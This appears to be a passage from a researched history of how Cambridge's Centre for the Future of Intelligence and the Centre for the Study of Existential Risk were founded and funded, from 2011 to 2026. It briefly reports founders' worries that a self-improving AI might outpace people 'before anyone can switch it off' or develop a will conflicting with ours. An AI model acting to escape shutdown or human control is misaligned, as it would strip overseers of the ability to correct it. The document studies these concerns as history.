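The evidence for Ghahramani's examples was uneven. Microsoft's ImageNet result from February 2015 supported his example about images, at least on a fixed test, but Shanahan's sofa example shows how a program could succeed on its own categories and fail on an ordinary object outside them. Shanahan said in January that self-driving technology was in place and not far from reaching consumers, but he expected cars to become more autonomous gradually over the next few years. Ghahramani did not say that human-level AI was close, and near-human performance on several separate tasks would not have shown that it was.

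His remark gave stronger support to the near-term part of the centre's remit. Programs that could classify photographs and steer cars already raised questions about jobs, weapons and legal responsibility, and would have raised them even if human-level AI proved impossible. Shanahan asked, for example, whether the owner, the manufacturer or the local highway authority would be liable for an accident involving a driverless car. Such questions did much to distinguish CFI from CSER, and they were urgent because the systems had begun to work. The long-term questions about superintelligence were older, so progress in machine learning may have mattered most to the bid because of the near-term ones.

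Trinity College made the boldest claim about timing. An unnamed writer there said that human-level machines "may come sooner than we think", where the university had said only that the date was hard to predict. Trinity gave no evidence for the claim and left out Ghahramani's statement, the only one that offered any evidence of rapid progress. The phrase may echo the general excitement about AI that year.

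The Oxford Martin School published statements by Bostrom and Goldin on 4 December. Bostrom said he was thrilled that Leverhulme had decided to support his fledgling field, and that it was good that the issues were getting more attention. Goldin said he was pleased to see research into AI's long-term impacts "growing rapidly" and attracting international funding. He was describing the growth of interest among academics and funders. The Future of Humanity Institute posted the same statements, including a typing error in Bostrom's third sentence, so its page is not independent evidence.

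The Cambridge, Trinity and Oxford announcements quote eight people: Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ghahramani, Russell, Hawking, Marshall, Bostrom and Goldin. One of them, the machine-learning professor Ghahramani, gave progress in machine learning as a reason for the centre.

### The version for people already worried about AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh added his own introduction when FLI published the press release. The university had promised to study the opportunities and challenges of AI in the short and long term. He wrote that the centre would concentrate on making AI safe and beneficial in the long term, though its remit would extend further. He connected it to the "Puerto Rico Agenda", his name for the programme of FLI's conference, and to Elon Musk's separate gift of $10 million for AI safety research, which he said had massively boosted the field. The university's release mentions neither the conference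 nor Musk.

In his introduction, he also made an argument for the centre that the university did not. Research on AI's long-term future needed talented people, who would join only if they could expect lasting careers. A ten-year grant would help provide such careers, and he hoped to raise longer-lasting money on top of it. This argument for stable funding would apply to any small, neglected field. When he explained why the field was growing, he named institutions and donors but not deep learning. He evidently knew about the technology, since he told readers about a symposium on AI's future at a leading machine-learning conference the following week, and perhaps he thought they needed no persuading.

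Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a third version for the effective altruists, *New Leverhulme Centre on the future of AI* (2015). It described the centre's remit as only "slightly" broader than CSER's and the proposal as "developed by us at CSER". It gave the ten posts as a minimum, because he and his colleagues were seeking matching funds. He also thanked the community for its financial and intellectual support. *OpenAI and other news* (2015), a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI safety, gave an account between his and the university's. It credited CSER with helping to secure the money, but described the new centre as independent and concerned with AI's social impact in the middle and long term.

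Each description suited its audience. The university wanted to interest the public and could not expect everyone to be concerned about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to recruit researchers and reassure supporters who cared about little besides superintelligence. Without the application, it is impossible to tell which description was closer to what the Trust had approved. The Trust's phrase, "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence", fits both, though it does not mention safety. Later evidence favours the broader description. In a forum comment years afterwards, Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that perhaps a quarter of CFI's staff, then put at the equivalent of 25 full-time posts, worked on questions specifically relevant to governing the most powerful AI.

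### What the participants remembered

None of the leading figures seems to have said publicly what persuaded the Trust. Price came nearest in 2020, when he recalled that the call seemed perfect for his group and that he and his partners proposed a centre to help create a new interdisciplinary community. This explains why they applied, but he did not report any comment from a referee or trustee. He also misdated the call, and he may have misdated Hawking's words about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He placed them at CFI's launch in 2016, but almost the same sentence had appeared in the press release ten months earlier, though Hawking may have repeated himself.

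In the newsletter, Price explains why the subject had become respectable. When he and his colleagues first invited Tallinn to lecture in Cambridge, the organisers worried that AI risk was not serious enough for a distinguished lecture series, and some thought it flaky. By 2020 nobody would have raised the question. Price gave CSER some of the credit and said that the Puerto Rico conference had helped give researchers a common purpose. As a founder of CSER, he was inclined to notice its influence, and he did not discuss what the spread of working AI systems had contributed to the subject's reputation in the same years.

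Stephen Cave, CFI's first executive director, was in a weaker position to know, because the post was still vacant at the time of the award. Ó hÉigeartaigh described filling it as the first priority. In *AI*, an interview for the magazine *The Long + Short*, Armstrong (2017) asked Cave about the value of working across disciplines. Cave answered that no single discipline owned the study of AI's impact or pursued it very systematically. He said thinking about AI was still at an early stage, so there was a chance to shape it and build a community around it. His explanation closely resembles Price's and would have satisfied the Trust's call almost word for word, but he was describing his job rather than the decision that created it.

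## The Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 2016 to 2026

CFI spent most of 2016 preparing to open and took seven months to find an executive director. Stephen Cave started on 4 July 2016, the day the University of Cambridge published *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016).

Cave had a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge and had taught there before he joined the Foreign Office. He had advised on policy, overseen international negotiations and served at the British embassy in Berlin, and he had written a popular book called *Immortality*. In the University of Cambridge's notice, Price said he was especially excited about Cave's international experience, because people needed to discuss AI globally. Price was academic director, and Ghahramani was the only one of CFI's three senior officers who worked on machine learning. The university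 put the centre in its School of Arts and Humanities, which probably made research on ethics and politics easier to start.

### The opening

Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016, and the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes a transcript of his speech. He began by claiming that there is no deep difference between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. He said it followed that computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He added that AI research was progressing rapidly, and took self-driving cars and a computer's victory at Go as signs of what was to come. He hoped that AI would help to end disease and poverty and undo some of the damage of industrialisation. The dangers he listed included autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption and, eventually, an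 AI with a will that conflicted with ours.

His opening claim is about what is possible in principle, and he could have made it decades earlier. In his remarks about cars and Go, he argues from recent progress, an argument Cambridge had not quoted from him in December 2015. AlphaGo had since become famous by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. He gave the speech ten months after the award, so it is good evidence of how Cambridge presented the centre once it was open, but not of why the Trust had paid for it.

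Hawking also recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and joked that he was "very glad that someone was listening to me". He did not say who had listened. If he meant the Trust, he was crediting public warnings about AI rather than advances in the technology. Nothing suggests, however, that he knew what the Trust's Board had discussed. At the launch he repeated the line about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, as Price remembered.

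Margaret Boden, an AI pioneer from the University of Sussex who sat on CFI's advisory board, spoke the same evening and said that AI's limitations created grave dangers if people used it uncritically. Hawking's fear was instead that machines might become too capable. CFI's work covered both concerns. In its launch notice, the University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first centre of its kind to examine both risks and benefits, in both the short and the long term.

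### The first projects and the people who worked on them

CFI planned seven projects for a three-year first phase. Cambridge named four of them at the opening: science, value and the future of intelligence; policy and responsible innovation; the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons; and trust and transparency. Other early subjects were AI and democracy, value alignment, kinds of intelligence, and agents and persons.

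Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher, led the transparency project, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). The project on agents and persons was more philosophical. The Leverhulme Centre described it as a study of whether AI systems might become agents or persons, and how that would affect people's sense of what a person is. One of its four strands looked for lessons in familiar non-human agents, such as corporations and nations. A company can sign contracts and owe debts although it has no body or feelings, so the comparison offers a way to think about a machine's responsibilities without first deciding whether the machine is conscious.

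Cave explained the project on kinds of intelligence to Armstrong in March 2017. He thought that people in the industry talked too much about human-level AI, because what they were building was nothing like a human. The first pocket calculator, for example, was vastly better than a person at arithmetic and did not make the occasional mistake. Other programs might be extremely good at one kind of reasoning and extremely bad at another, in combinations never found in people. Cave wanted an "atlas of intelligence" that would cover crows and octopuses as well as machines.

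If Cave was right, "when will AI reach the human level?" has no single answer, because a machine may pass people at one ability decades before another. Cambridge had argued for the centre in 2015 partly on the grounds that machines might first reach the human level and then go beyond it. That argument can still hold, but only if its supporters make it separately for each ability. Cave also had a political reason for the project. He said Western philosophers had long held that the intelligent should rule, so a decision about who or what counts as intelligent affects who gets power and rights.

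Most of the ten projects that Price later counted had a postdoctoral researcher. If each researcher worked on only one project, there were at least six posts, and possibly more than the ten or so that Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected. No list of the posts actually filled has been found. Ó hÉigeartaigh later estimated that CFI's entire staff was equivalent to 25 full-time posts. If each post cost £50,000 a year, the total would be £1.25 million a year, more than the Trust's grant could provide on average, so CFI almost certainly had other money by then.

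The Templeton World Charity Foundation was another funder. According to the University of Cambridge, it awarded a major grant to Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon of the English faculty for the Global AI Narratives project, based at CFI, on which they worked with Cave and Beth Singler. The project studied how different cultures understand AI. Cave had told Armstrong that he wanted more research on this, citing Japan's acceptance of robots as an example.

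### From projects to programmes

By 2021 Cave was overseeing five programmes, according to *Stephen Cave*, a conference biography from the Stavros Niarchos Foundation. The table pairs each of the five programmes that CFI came to list with the early work closest to it in subject. The matches are inferred from the titles, and CFI may have moved people and money between them differently.

| Later programme | Closest early work | Main difference |
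|---|---|---|
| AI: Futures and Responsibility | Value alignment, policy, autonomous weapons | Run jointly with CSER |
| AI: Trust and Society | Trust and transparency, AI and democracy | Society is now in the title |
| Kinds of Intelligence | Kinds of intelligence | None in the title |
| AI: Narrative and Justice | Narratives about AI | Justice is now in the title |
| Philosophy and Ethics of AI | Agents and persons; science and value | A broader heading |

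Kinds of Intelligence was the only early project to keep its name. Value alignment and autonomous weapons, two subjects that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had stressed in 2015, no longer had a programme named after them. There was now a programme named after justice, which had not been in the title of any project announced at the opening. These titles suggest that the humanities and social sciences had become more prominent, though they are weak evidence of how much work was done under each.

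The long-term work belonged to the programme AI: Futures and Responsibility, whose researchers aimed to make the long-term impacts of AI safe and beneficial. They planned to study how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, look for measures likely to help across many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to get them adopted. This was close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised the AI safety community in 2015, although it was now one of five programmes and was shared with CSER.

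### The Animal-AI Olympics

CFI's best-known technical project grew out of the work on kinds of intelligence and Shanahan's plan, with Cheke and Clayton, to compare human, animal and machine minds. Matthew Crosby, a researcher at Imperial, turned the idea into a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which opened in July 2019. Entrants had to write programs that could pass the kind of tests psychologists give animals.

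Each test took place in a walled, simulated arena. The program controlled a simple body that could move forwards and backwards and turn. It received an image of what lay in front of the body, as an animal would see it, and earned points by reaching food within a time limit. The arena might also contain obstacles, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and zones that ended the attempt. In one type of test, the food rolled out of sight behind a wall, and a program could succeed only if it acted as though the food still existed, an ability psychologists call object permanence. In another, the program had to move away from visible food to get round a barrier.

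The organisers gave entrants the arena and its objects so that they could build their own training exercises, but kept the tests secret. In DeepMind's Atari experiment, by contrast, a program practised the same game that the researchers later scored it on, so it could learn a routine that worked only in that game. To do well on the hidden tests, a program had to have learned something more general about space and objects.

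Dozens of teams entered, and the two highest-scoring programs were Trrrrr and ironbar. A group that included Crosby, Shanahan and Cheke later gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten, and published the comparison in 2022. The children and the programs did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better than the programs when they had to take a detour, work out where food must be by ruling out other places, or remember an object that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at tests that required tools.

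The result supports Cave's view that a machine's abilities need not improve together. It covers only programs trained for this arena in 2019, and does not show how later AI systems would perform. The competition also depended on progress in deep learning, which the Trust had not mentioned in 2015. That progress had made it practical to train a program to act on images alone, and without it the organisers would have had little to test.

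### The dispute over present and future harms

CFI's breadth left it open to criticism from two sides. In June 2016, shortly before Cave started, the researcher Kate Crawford argued in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination AI systems were already causing. Readers who agreed with her might have welcomed CFI's later work on justice but wished its opening had included less discussion of machines with wills of their own.

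People who worried mainly about catastrophe could make the opposite complaint. Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised them a centre with long-term safety at its core, but he later estimated that a quarter of the staff worked on governing the most powerful AI, which comes to only about six of the 25 posts. Cave's priorities would not have reassured them either, since he told Armstrong in 2017 that a public backlash, like the one against genetically modified food, was as big a risk as the dangers of the technology itself. He said a backlash could prevent people from enjoying AI's benefits.

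CFI's other work displaced research on long-term risk if the alternative was a centre that won the same grant and spent all of it on long-term safety. That centre would have had 19 more posts in the field, but it would have broken the promises its founders had made about short-term questions. It is more realistic to compare CFI with no centre at all, since a narrower bid might well have failed the Trust's test of novelty. By that comparison, CFI's six posts on long-term risk were a gain.

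The Templeton foundation paid for the Global AI Narratives project, which studied how cultures imagine AI, and there is no sign that it would have offered the same money for value alignment. The project may therefore have taken little from the long-term work except some of Cave's attention. The argument is weaker for posts funded by the Leverhulme grant, because CFI could have spent that money on something else.

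Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both members of the centre's community, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the division into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. Transparency is one such connection, because doctors need to know why a program recommends a treatment, and anyone trying to control a much more powerful system would need to know why it was about to act.

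In 2020 Carina Prunkl at Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at CFI published a closer analysis, which is one of the centre's more useful contributions to AI ethics. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions:

- Capabilities: is the research about systems that exist now or about much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon or last far into the future?
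- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: are the effects modest in scale or extreme?

Research on existing AI systems can address effects that are distant, uncertain and large, though people often assume that it must be about immediate, well-understood and limited ones. In 2017, Cave described a worry of this kind. He imagined doctors relying on diagnostic programs until they did little more than type in symptoms and read out the answer, and he asked who would then know about medicine. He then imagined a prosperous society whose members had no meaningful work and escaped into virtual reality. The first step would need programs similar to those that doctors already had. The full effects are speculative, might take decades and could be very large, so calling the worry either near-term or long-term would leave out most of what matters about it.

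Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions make disagreements clearer, but a centre must still choose what to fund. If it spends a salary on a historian of robot stories, it cannot use that money to pay an alignment researcher, whatever labels the two use. Somebody who thinks extreme risks matter most can accept the whole analysis and still conclude that CFI should have assigned more of its staff to those risks.

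### Who runs the centre in 2026

Price remained academic director until October 2021, about a year after he retired from his professorship, and then stayed on as chair of CFI's strategy group. Cave later became academic director. By July 2026 Rachel Adams had become executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*. Adams founded and leads the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable approaches to AI. Her appointment fits the centre's growing interest in justice.

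CFI and CSER are now two of the three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cave co-directs. The institute's *People* page lists Adams and CSER's director, Sonja Amadae, among its 53 staff and associates. Once CFI had its grant, Cambridge no longer had to keep the two centres apart to meet the Trust's demand for novelty.

CFI's partnership outside Cambridge has shrunk. In September 2026 CFI listed spokes at Imperial and Berkeley but not at Oxford. The Oxford spoke may have ended because FHI closed in 2024, although Oxford could have continued it elsewhere in the university.

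### Whether the money has run out

CFI received the £10 million as a grant to spend. Online summaries sometimes wrongly call it an endowment, which is money that an institution invests and keeps so that it can live on the returns. The Leverhulme Trust withdraws 3 per cent a year from its own investments. At that rate, a £10 million endowment would provide £300,000 a year indefinitely, enough for six researchers at £50,000 each, whereas a £10 million grant spread over ten years provides £1 million a year and then ends. CFI would need an endowment of about £33 million to keep spending £1 million a year at the Trust's rate.

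The grant's ten years are over or nearly over. They ended in December 2025 if they began with the award, in July 2026 if they began with Cave's arrival, and will end on 19 October 2026 if they began with the opening. The formal start date does not appear to be public, and no extension appears to have been announced. CFI may also have underspent while it was still hiring and been allowed to spend the remainder later. It is therefore uncertain whether Leverhulme money still pays any of its salaries in October 2026.

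The Trust's accounts do not resolve this. The Trust records the whole cost of a grant as a liability when it makes the award, so later payments to CFI would not appear as new grants. It made no awards to research centres in 2023 or 2024, which rules out a second centre grant to CFI in those years. The centre on AI and human life that it chose in March 2025 was new. The Trust reviews every centre after five years, and CFI presumably passed, since it continued well past that point.

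The Trust does not normally renew a centre's funding, and CFI would struggle to enter the next competition under another name. Besides the rule against duplicating existing research, the terms in the University of Cambridge's *Restricted Call*, a notice to its own academics, required a new centre to add substantially to what smaller initiatives could do. A proposal to continue CFI's work would have to explain what it added to CFI.

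Cambridge bears the overheads that the Trust does not pay for, and the government's Research Charities Support Fund contributes to such costs at universities. Neither arrangement determines who will pay for researchers after the Leverhulme grant ends. But Cambridge presumably expects the centre to continue, because it appointed Adams as both research professor and executive director when the grant was at or near its end.

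## Jaan Tallinn, other donors and the growth of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Price, Rees and Tallinn announced CSER on their own initiative, without a call for bids, and then looked for donors, starting with Tallinn himself. The centre had hardly any money for research in its first two years. It then grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, while CFI was winning its grant and preparing to open.

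### From a taxi to a proposed centre

When Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in 2011, he was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a *New York Times* essay, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was less pessimistic, but Tallinn's commitment impressed him. Price already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, and thought he could help bring the two men and their circles together.

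In February 2012 Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy hosted Tallinn's lecture "The intelligence stairway", which some of the organisers had thought flaky. By June the three men had formed a "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk". In November the University of Cambridge announced that the three were proposing a centre, and it later dated CSER's foundation to that month. In January 2013, however, Price still described himself as a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre.

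He defined existential risks as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", because they come from human technology. This definition excluded asteroids and volcanoes, which he thought were better understood and probably less dangerous.

### What each founder wanted

Tallinn's concern began with an online essay he found in 2007, when he had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do. The essay, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the institute now called MIRI, predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, and spent most of a year reading them. The two men then talked for four hours in a Californian café, and Tallinn gave the institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than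 $600,000.

In a 2018 interview at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, Tallinn said that the idea of recursive self-improvement had persuaded him. If a machine can improve its own design, each improvement may help it find the next, and its abilities could surpass people's before anyone can switch it off. Tallinn had come across the idea on Yudkowsky's blog, but he traced it to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965.

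Deep learning came up in the same interview only as part of "one competing theory" of how things might go wrong. In that theory, neural networks could match or exceed human ability without being able to understand themselves. People would then no longer be the best planners on the planet, even without a sudden escape from a laboratory. Tallinn found this plausible but messier, and said he missed the days when there was one crisp idea.

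Fortune (2020) reported instead that Tallinn's concern began with his investment in DeepMind. This is unlikely, because DeepMind started in 2010, three years after he found the essay and about a year after he met Yudkowsky. The investment may have strengthened a worry he already had.

Rees had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. Price wrote that Rees's work focused mostly on biotechnology. Rees used the phrase "by error or by terror" for the danger that someone might release an engineered organism by accident or on purpose.

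Many engineered pandemics would be catastrophic without being existential, Price told Sergay, a journalist who interviewed CSER's leaders for a series about projects that the Templeton World Charity Foundation had supported. He said an existential case would need something like a virus that attacked every species of grass. Tallinn ranked synthetic biology close behind AI because it was a cheap means of destruction. He thought people could at least use their intelligence to control synthetic biology, which might not work against a more intelligent machine.

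Price admitted in the university's announcement that such worries could sound like science fiction. He argued that this made matters worse, because if the risks were real, scholars' embarrassment would be "an additional danger". He wanted Cambridge to lend the subject "academic respectability". He later told Sergay that he was no specialist in any of the technologies and described his role as "academic engineering", building the communities that could study them.

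Tallinn saw his own usefulness similarly. He said he could lend the reputation he had earned at Skype to arguments that people would otherwise ignore, and gave winning over Price as an example. This explains how the concern spread from a blog to a university, though Tallinn's success with Skype was not evidence that the argument was right.

### What they said about progress in AI

The founders' first joint statement came a few months before the object-recognition breakthrough of autumn 2012. In the version in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), they traced the dangers to "progress in AI" as well as to biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. They named no specific AI result.

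The November announcement came just after the breakthrough and did not mention it. The university did write that AI for specific tasks was developing rapidly, "from financial trading to face recognition", and cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of computer chips. Price and Tallinn relied instead on the argument from human brains that Cambridge repeated for CFI in 2015, and on Good's 47-year-old argument about self-improvement.

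Price set out his reasoning more fully in January 2013. He added to the point that biology limits human brains but not computers, saying that human intelligence has stayed about the same for many thousands of years. If technology overtook it, he argued, the most important constant in human life would start to change, and he saw no strong reason to be confident that people would come through the change well.

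In that essay Price answered critics who thought AI had achieved too little to be worth worrying about. He pointed again to the brain as proof that machine intelligence is possible, and mentioned that machines already drove cars to show that they could control things. He did not mention that computers had just become much better at recognising photographs, probably because he had not noticed these neural-network results or did not think they mattered to his case.

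### From seed money to a staff

Tallinn started the centre with nearly $200,000. His reason was that AI might destroy humanity, which is an importance reason under the classification used for the Leverhulme grant. Because he chose this cause himself and has explained why at length, it is significant that he credited an argument from 1965 rather than any recent advance.

Other early sponsors paid for a year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing and publicity. CSER also applied to the European Research Council for a grant called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The reviewers ranked the proposal highly but did not select it in the final round.

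In spring 2015 the centre could finally hire, and Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on a two-year project, "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". Applicants could propose their own projects in no more than 1,500 words. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, joined from Google in September, and Yang Liu, who worked on decision theory, joined from Columbia University in October. Bonnie Wintle, who studied methods of spotting new dangers early, was due to follow in February 2016. By then Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to run CSER full-time, and the centre had funding for half of Price's time.

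The largest known early grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton had endowed. The grant began on 1 October 2015 and provided $2,744,668 over three years for a project directed by Price, nearly fourteen times Tallinn's first outlay. This was about $915,000 a year, while CFI could receive up to £1 million a year (then about $1.5 million) from Leverhulme.

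The stated purpose of the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* begins with scientists' worry that new technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, "may soon pose more direct catastrophic threats". These technologies might put the power to do great harm into very few human hands or, in the case of AI, "take it out of our hands altogether". The risks had also received little serious scientific attention, which was another reason for the project.

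This reason concerns AI's importance, since it rests on what AI might do and cites no advance in machine learning. But it may not be the foundation's own reasoning. The text is written partly in the voice of the Cambridge team ("we will refine the model"), and the foundation added a disclaimer that the opinions were not necessarily its own. The applicants probably wrote most of it. By publishing the text, the foundation at least accepted it as a description of what it was funding.

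Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that none of CSER's recent work would have happened without Templeton, because conventional funders did not easily support research that crossed disciplines and looked far ahead. Gratitude was to be expected in his funder's own series, but his explanation fits the centre's failure with the European Research Council. The Leverhulme Trust's director had hoped to attract similar proposals that struggled to find funding elsewhere.

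In October 2015 CSER advertised four posts on the Templeton project. One researcher would study how to evaluate extreme risks, including how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Another would ask whether the habits of science discourage people from studying such risks. A third would study how to encourage inventors to be responsible without stopping invention. The fourth recruit would manage the projects, a job that Ó hÉigeartaigh called the centre's biggest bottleneck.

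Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) that the centre had eight researchers but a serious shortage of administrators, because most of the grants could not be used to pay for them. He also warned that, without new money, the centre's funding would end in September 2018.

### How much of the money was for AI

Neither large sum was tied to AI. Tallinn gave because of his concern about AI, but he seems to have deliberately chosen a centre that also studied other dangers. He told *Popular Science* that subjects such as climate change and nuclear war were "really just gateway drugs", meaning that people might come to CSER because of a familiar threat and then become interested in AI, which worried him most. The Templeton money was for technological risks in general.

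Of the seven researchers Ó hÉigeartaigh named in 2016, only Liu worked mainly on AI. The others studied biological risks, law, population ethics, the culture of science, ways of classifying catastrophes and ways of spotting them early. Two of the centre's ten research areas at the time were about AI: Liu's decision theory and an early attempt to define milestones in AI progress.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the Templeton grant paid for five postdocs, and he seems to have counted the work on decision theory and AI among their subjects. If one post in five was about AI and the whole grant is divided in the same proportion, a rough estimate of AI's share is $550,000. Adding all of Tallinn's first gift brings it to about $750,000, or a quarter of the grant and gift combined. The true share could be lower, since Tallinn's money also supported general work, or higher if the senior staff spent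 much of their time on AI.

CSER planned more AI research for the following year, on technical safety, policy, autonomous weapons and possibly cybersecurity. It relied on partners for most of this work, including CFI and the joint centre with Oxford that FLI had funded. CFI was about to recruit five postdocs in Cambridge, so Leverhulme money would soon pay for more AI researchers there than CSER's own grants did. Ó hÉigeartaigh could keep CSER's research broad because CFI was taking on much of the AI research.

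By the time Sergay interviewed him, Ó hÉigeartaigh was also using the state of the technology as an argument. He said that existing AI was not capable enough to be a catastrophic risk but that "progress is happening very quickly", and he named machine learning as the dominant approach. He was a recipient of Templeton's grant and spoke after it had begun, so his remarks do not show why Templeton gave the money.

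### The critics and the founders' replies

Some of the first sceptics shared the founders' general worry. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that he feared designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. Other sceptics said that nobody could define intelligence, or that human minds differ fundamentally from computers.

Price answered both by asking what a machine could do. People dominate other species because they are better at controlling their surroundings, and a machine might become better still without being able to write philosophy. His example was an automated furniture factory that causes harm in the same way as Bostrom's paperclip machine. He asked anyone who still thought machines could not reach the human level whether a machine could match a fish or an early mammal. Wherever the sceptic drew the line, Price asked what biology had done at the next step that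 no machine could do.

The question is much harder for someone who believes that human-level AI is impossible than for someone who thinks it is centuries away. Price wrote only that he saw no good reason to rule it out within a period that people could reasonably care about. He also borrowed Tallinn's comparison of precautions to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even when an accident is unlikely. But wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas a common complaint about CSER's subject was that it took attention from other problems.

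Kate Crawford made this complaint in the *New York Times* in 2016, and Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, made it to *Popular Science* in 2018. Lyons also said that some present problems, such as biased algorithms, might be early forms of the problems superintelligence would bring. Tallinn replied that superintelligence posed unique threats. At a college dinner he said, "I am not interested in near-term risks."

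That explains his priorities but doesn't justify them, because spending more on a unique threat can still be a poor use of money. But Lyons's complaint applies better to Tallinn than to CSER, because most of CSER's staff worked on neither superintelligence nor biased algorithms.

The argument resumed when AI became front-page news. Price (2023) responded to press articles that dismissed existential risk from AI, including one that called it "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) defended the general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He argued that scientists usually sort good fringe ideas from bad ones in the end, but that with an extreme risk the delay could be fatal. CSER had held a workshop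 on this problem in 2017, at which researchers from controversial fields described what their work had done to their reputations.

Price's rule is sound up to a point, since a risk can be real even if nobody has observed it, but a great many ideas would satisfy it. Price applied it to cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can occur in a simple laboratory cell, because a new source of clean energy would be so valuable. He conceded that far more fringe proposals have failed than have been vindicated. A centre with eight researchers still has to decide which unlikely disasters to pay people to study, and to do that it needs to estimate how likely each one is. When Sergay asked him for the chance of an existential disaster this century from AI or synthetic biology, Price guessed between zero and 10 per cent, and stressed that he was no expert.

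### Later money and the centre in 2025 and 2026

CSER raised the money to continue after 2018. In *Fundraising Success*, CSER thanked donors including the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Blavatnik Family Foundation, and planned to expand its work up to 2024. Catherine Rhodes, who had joined to work on biological risks, became executive director, while Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and took charge of AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme shared with CFI.

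The Templeton World Charity Foundation made a second grant, for "A Science of Global Risk". Its published purpose lists pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples of risks that researchers should study together because they "will not emerge in isolation". The grant is again justified by the importance of the problem, but AI is now only one of several dangers, and the concern is that people will use it to do harm.

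CSER's best-known work on AI was a 2018 report, written with FHI and others, on how criminals, states and propagandists might exploit machine learning. In early 2019 OpenAI held back part of its research on a language model, citing the danger of misuse. *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge submission to the 2021 national assessment of university research, presents this decision as an effect of the report. The assessment helps to determine funding, so Cambridge had a financial interest in claiming influence, but it could cite a testimonial from the Partnership on AI. The decision followed the report's advice, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons for it.

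Tallinn remained a donor, at least indirectly. According to the EA Forum, CSER had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. Tallinn has been that fund's main backer. In about 2017 he decided to give money away faster. He told an audience at Effective Altruism Global, half-joking, that the human economy might well not survive human-level AI, so there was no point in still being rich when it arrived.

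Carl Feinberg, an investor who made his fortune in software, has also made what Cambridge calls a "transformative" gift. He said in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* that he funds theoretical physics to advance civilisation and CSER "to help preserve it". In Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization*, he mentioned floods, solar flares and pandemics as well as "AI run amok". He too gives because he thinks the cause is important, but his concern is with disasters in general, so he might also have been satisfied with a fund for protecting electricity grids.

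In January 2025 CSER listed the historian Matthew Connelly as director, with Rees and Tallinn on its advisory board. By 2026 Sonja Amadae had succeeded him. CSER's administration now overlaps with that of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Clare Arnstein, for example, has been both CSER's co-ordinator and the institute's deputy manager.

The institute's staff list covers several centres, so it does not show how large CSER itself is. CSER's AI researchers are also hard to count. Much of their work belongs to AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme CSER shares with CFI, so the same researcher can be counted towards growth at both centres.

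## Elon Musk's gift and the Oxford–Cambridge Strategic AI Research Centre

CSER's early donors paid for research on many dangers, but Elon Musk gave money for AI alone. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI ran the programme, and its largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre shared by FHI and CSER. FLI publicly justified the programme by pointing to the field's recent success, which the Leverhulme Trust never did when it funded CFI.

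### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Tallinn and CSER supported the event, and the organising committee included Russell, Shanahan and the three founders of DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Several speakers later released their slides, but the programme has no slides from Musk.

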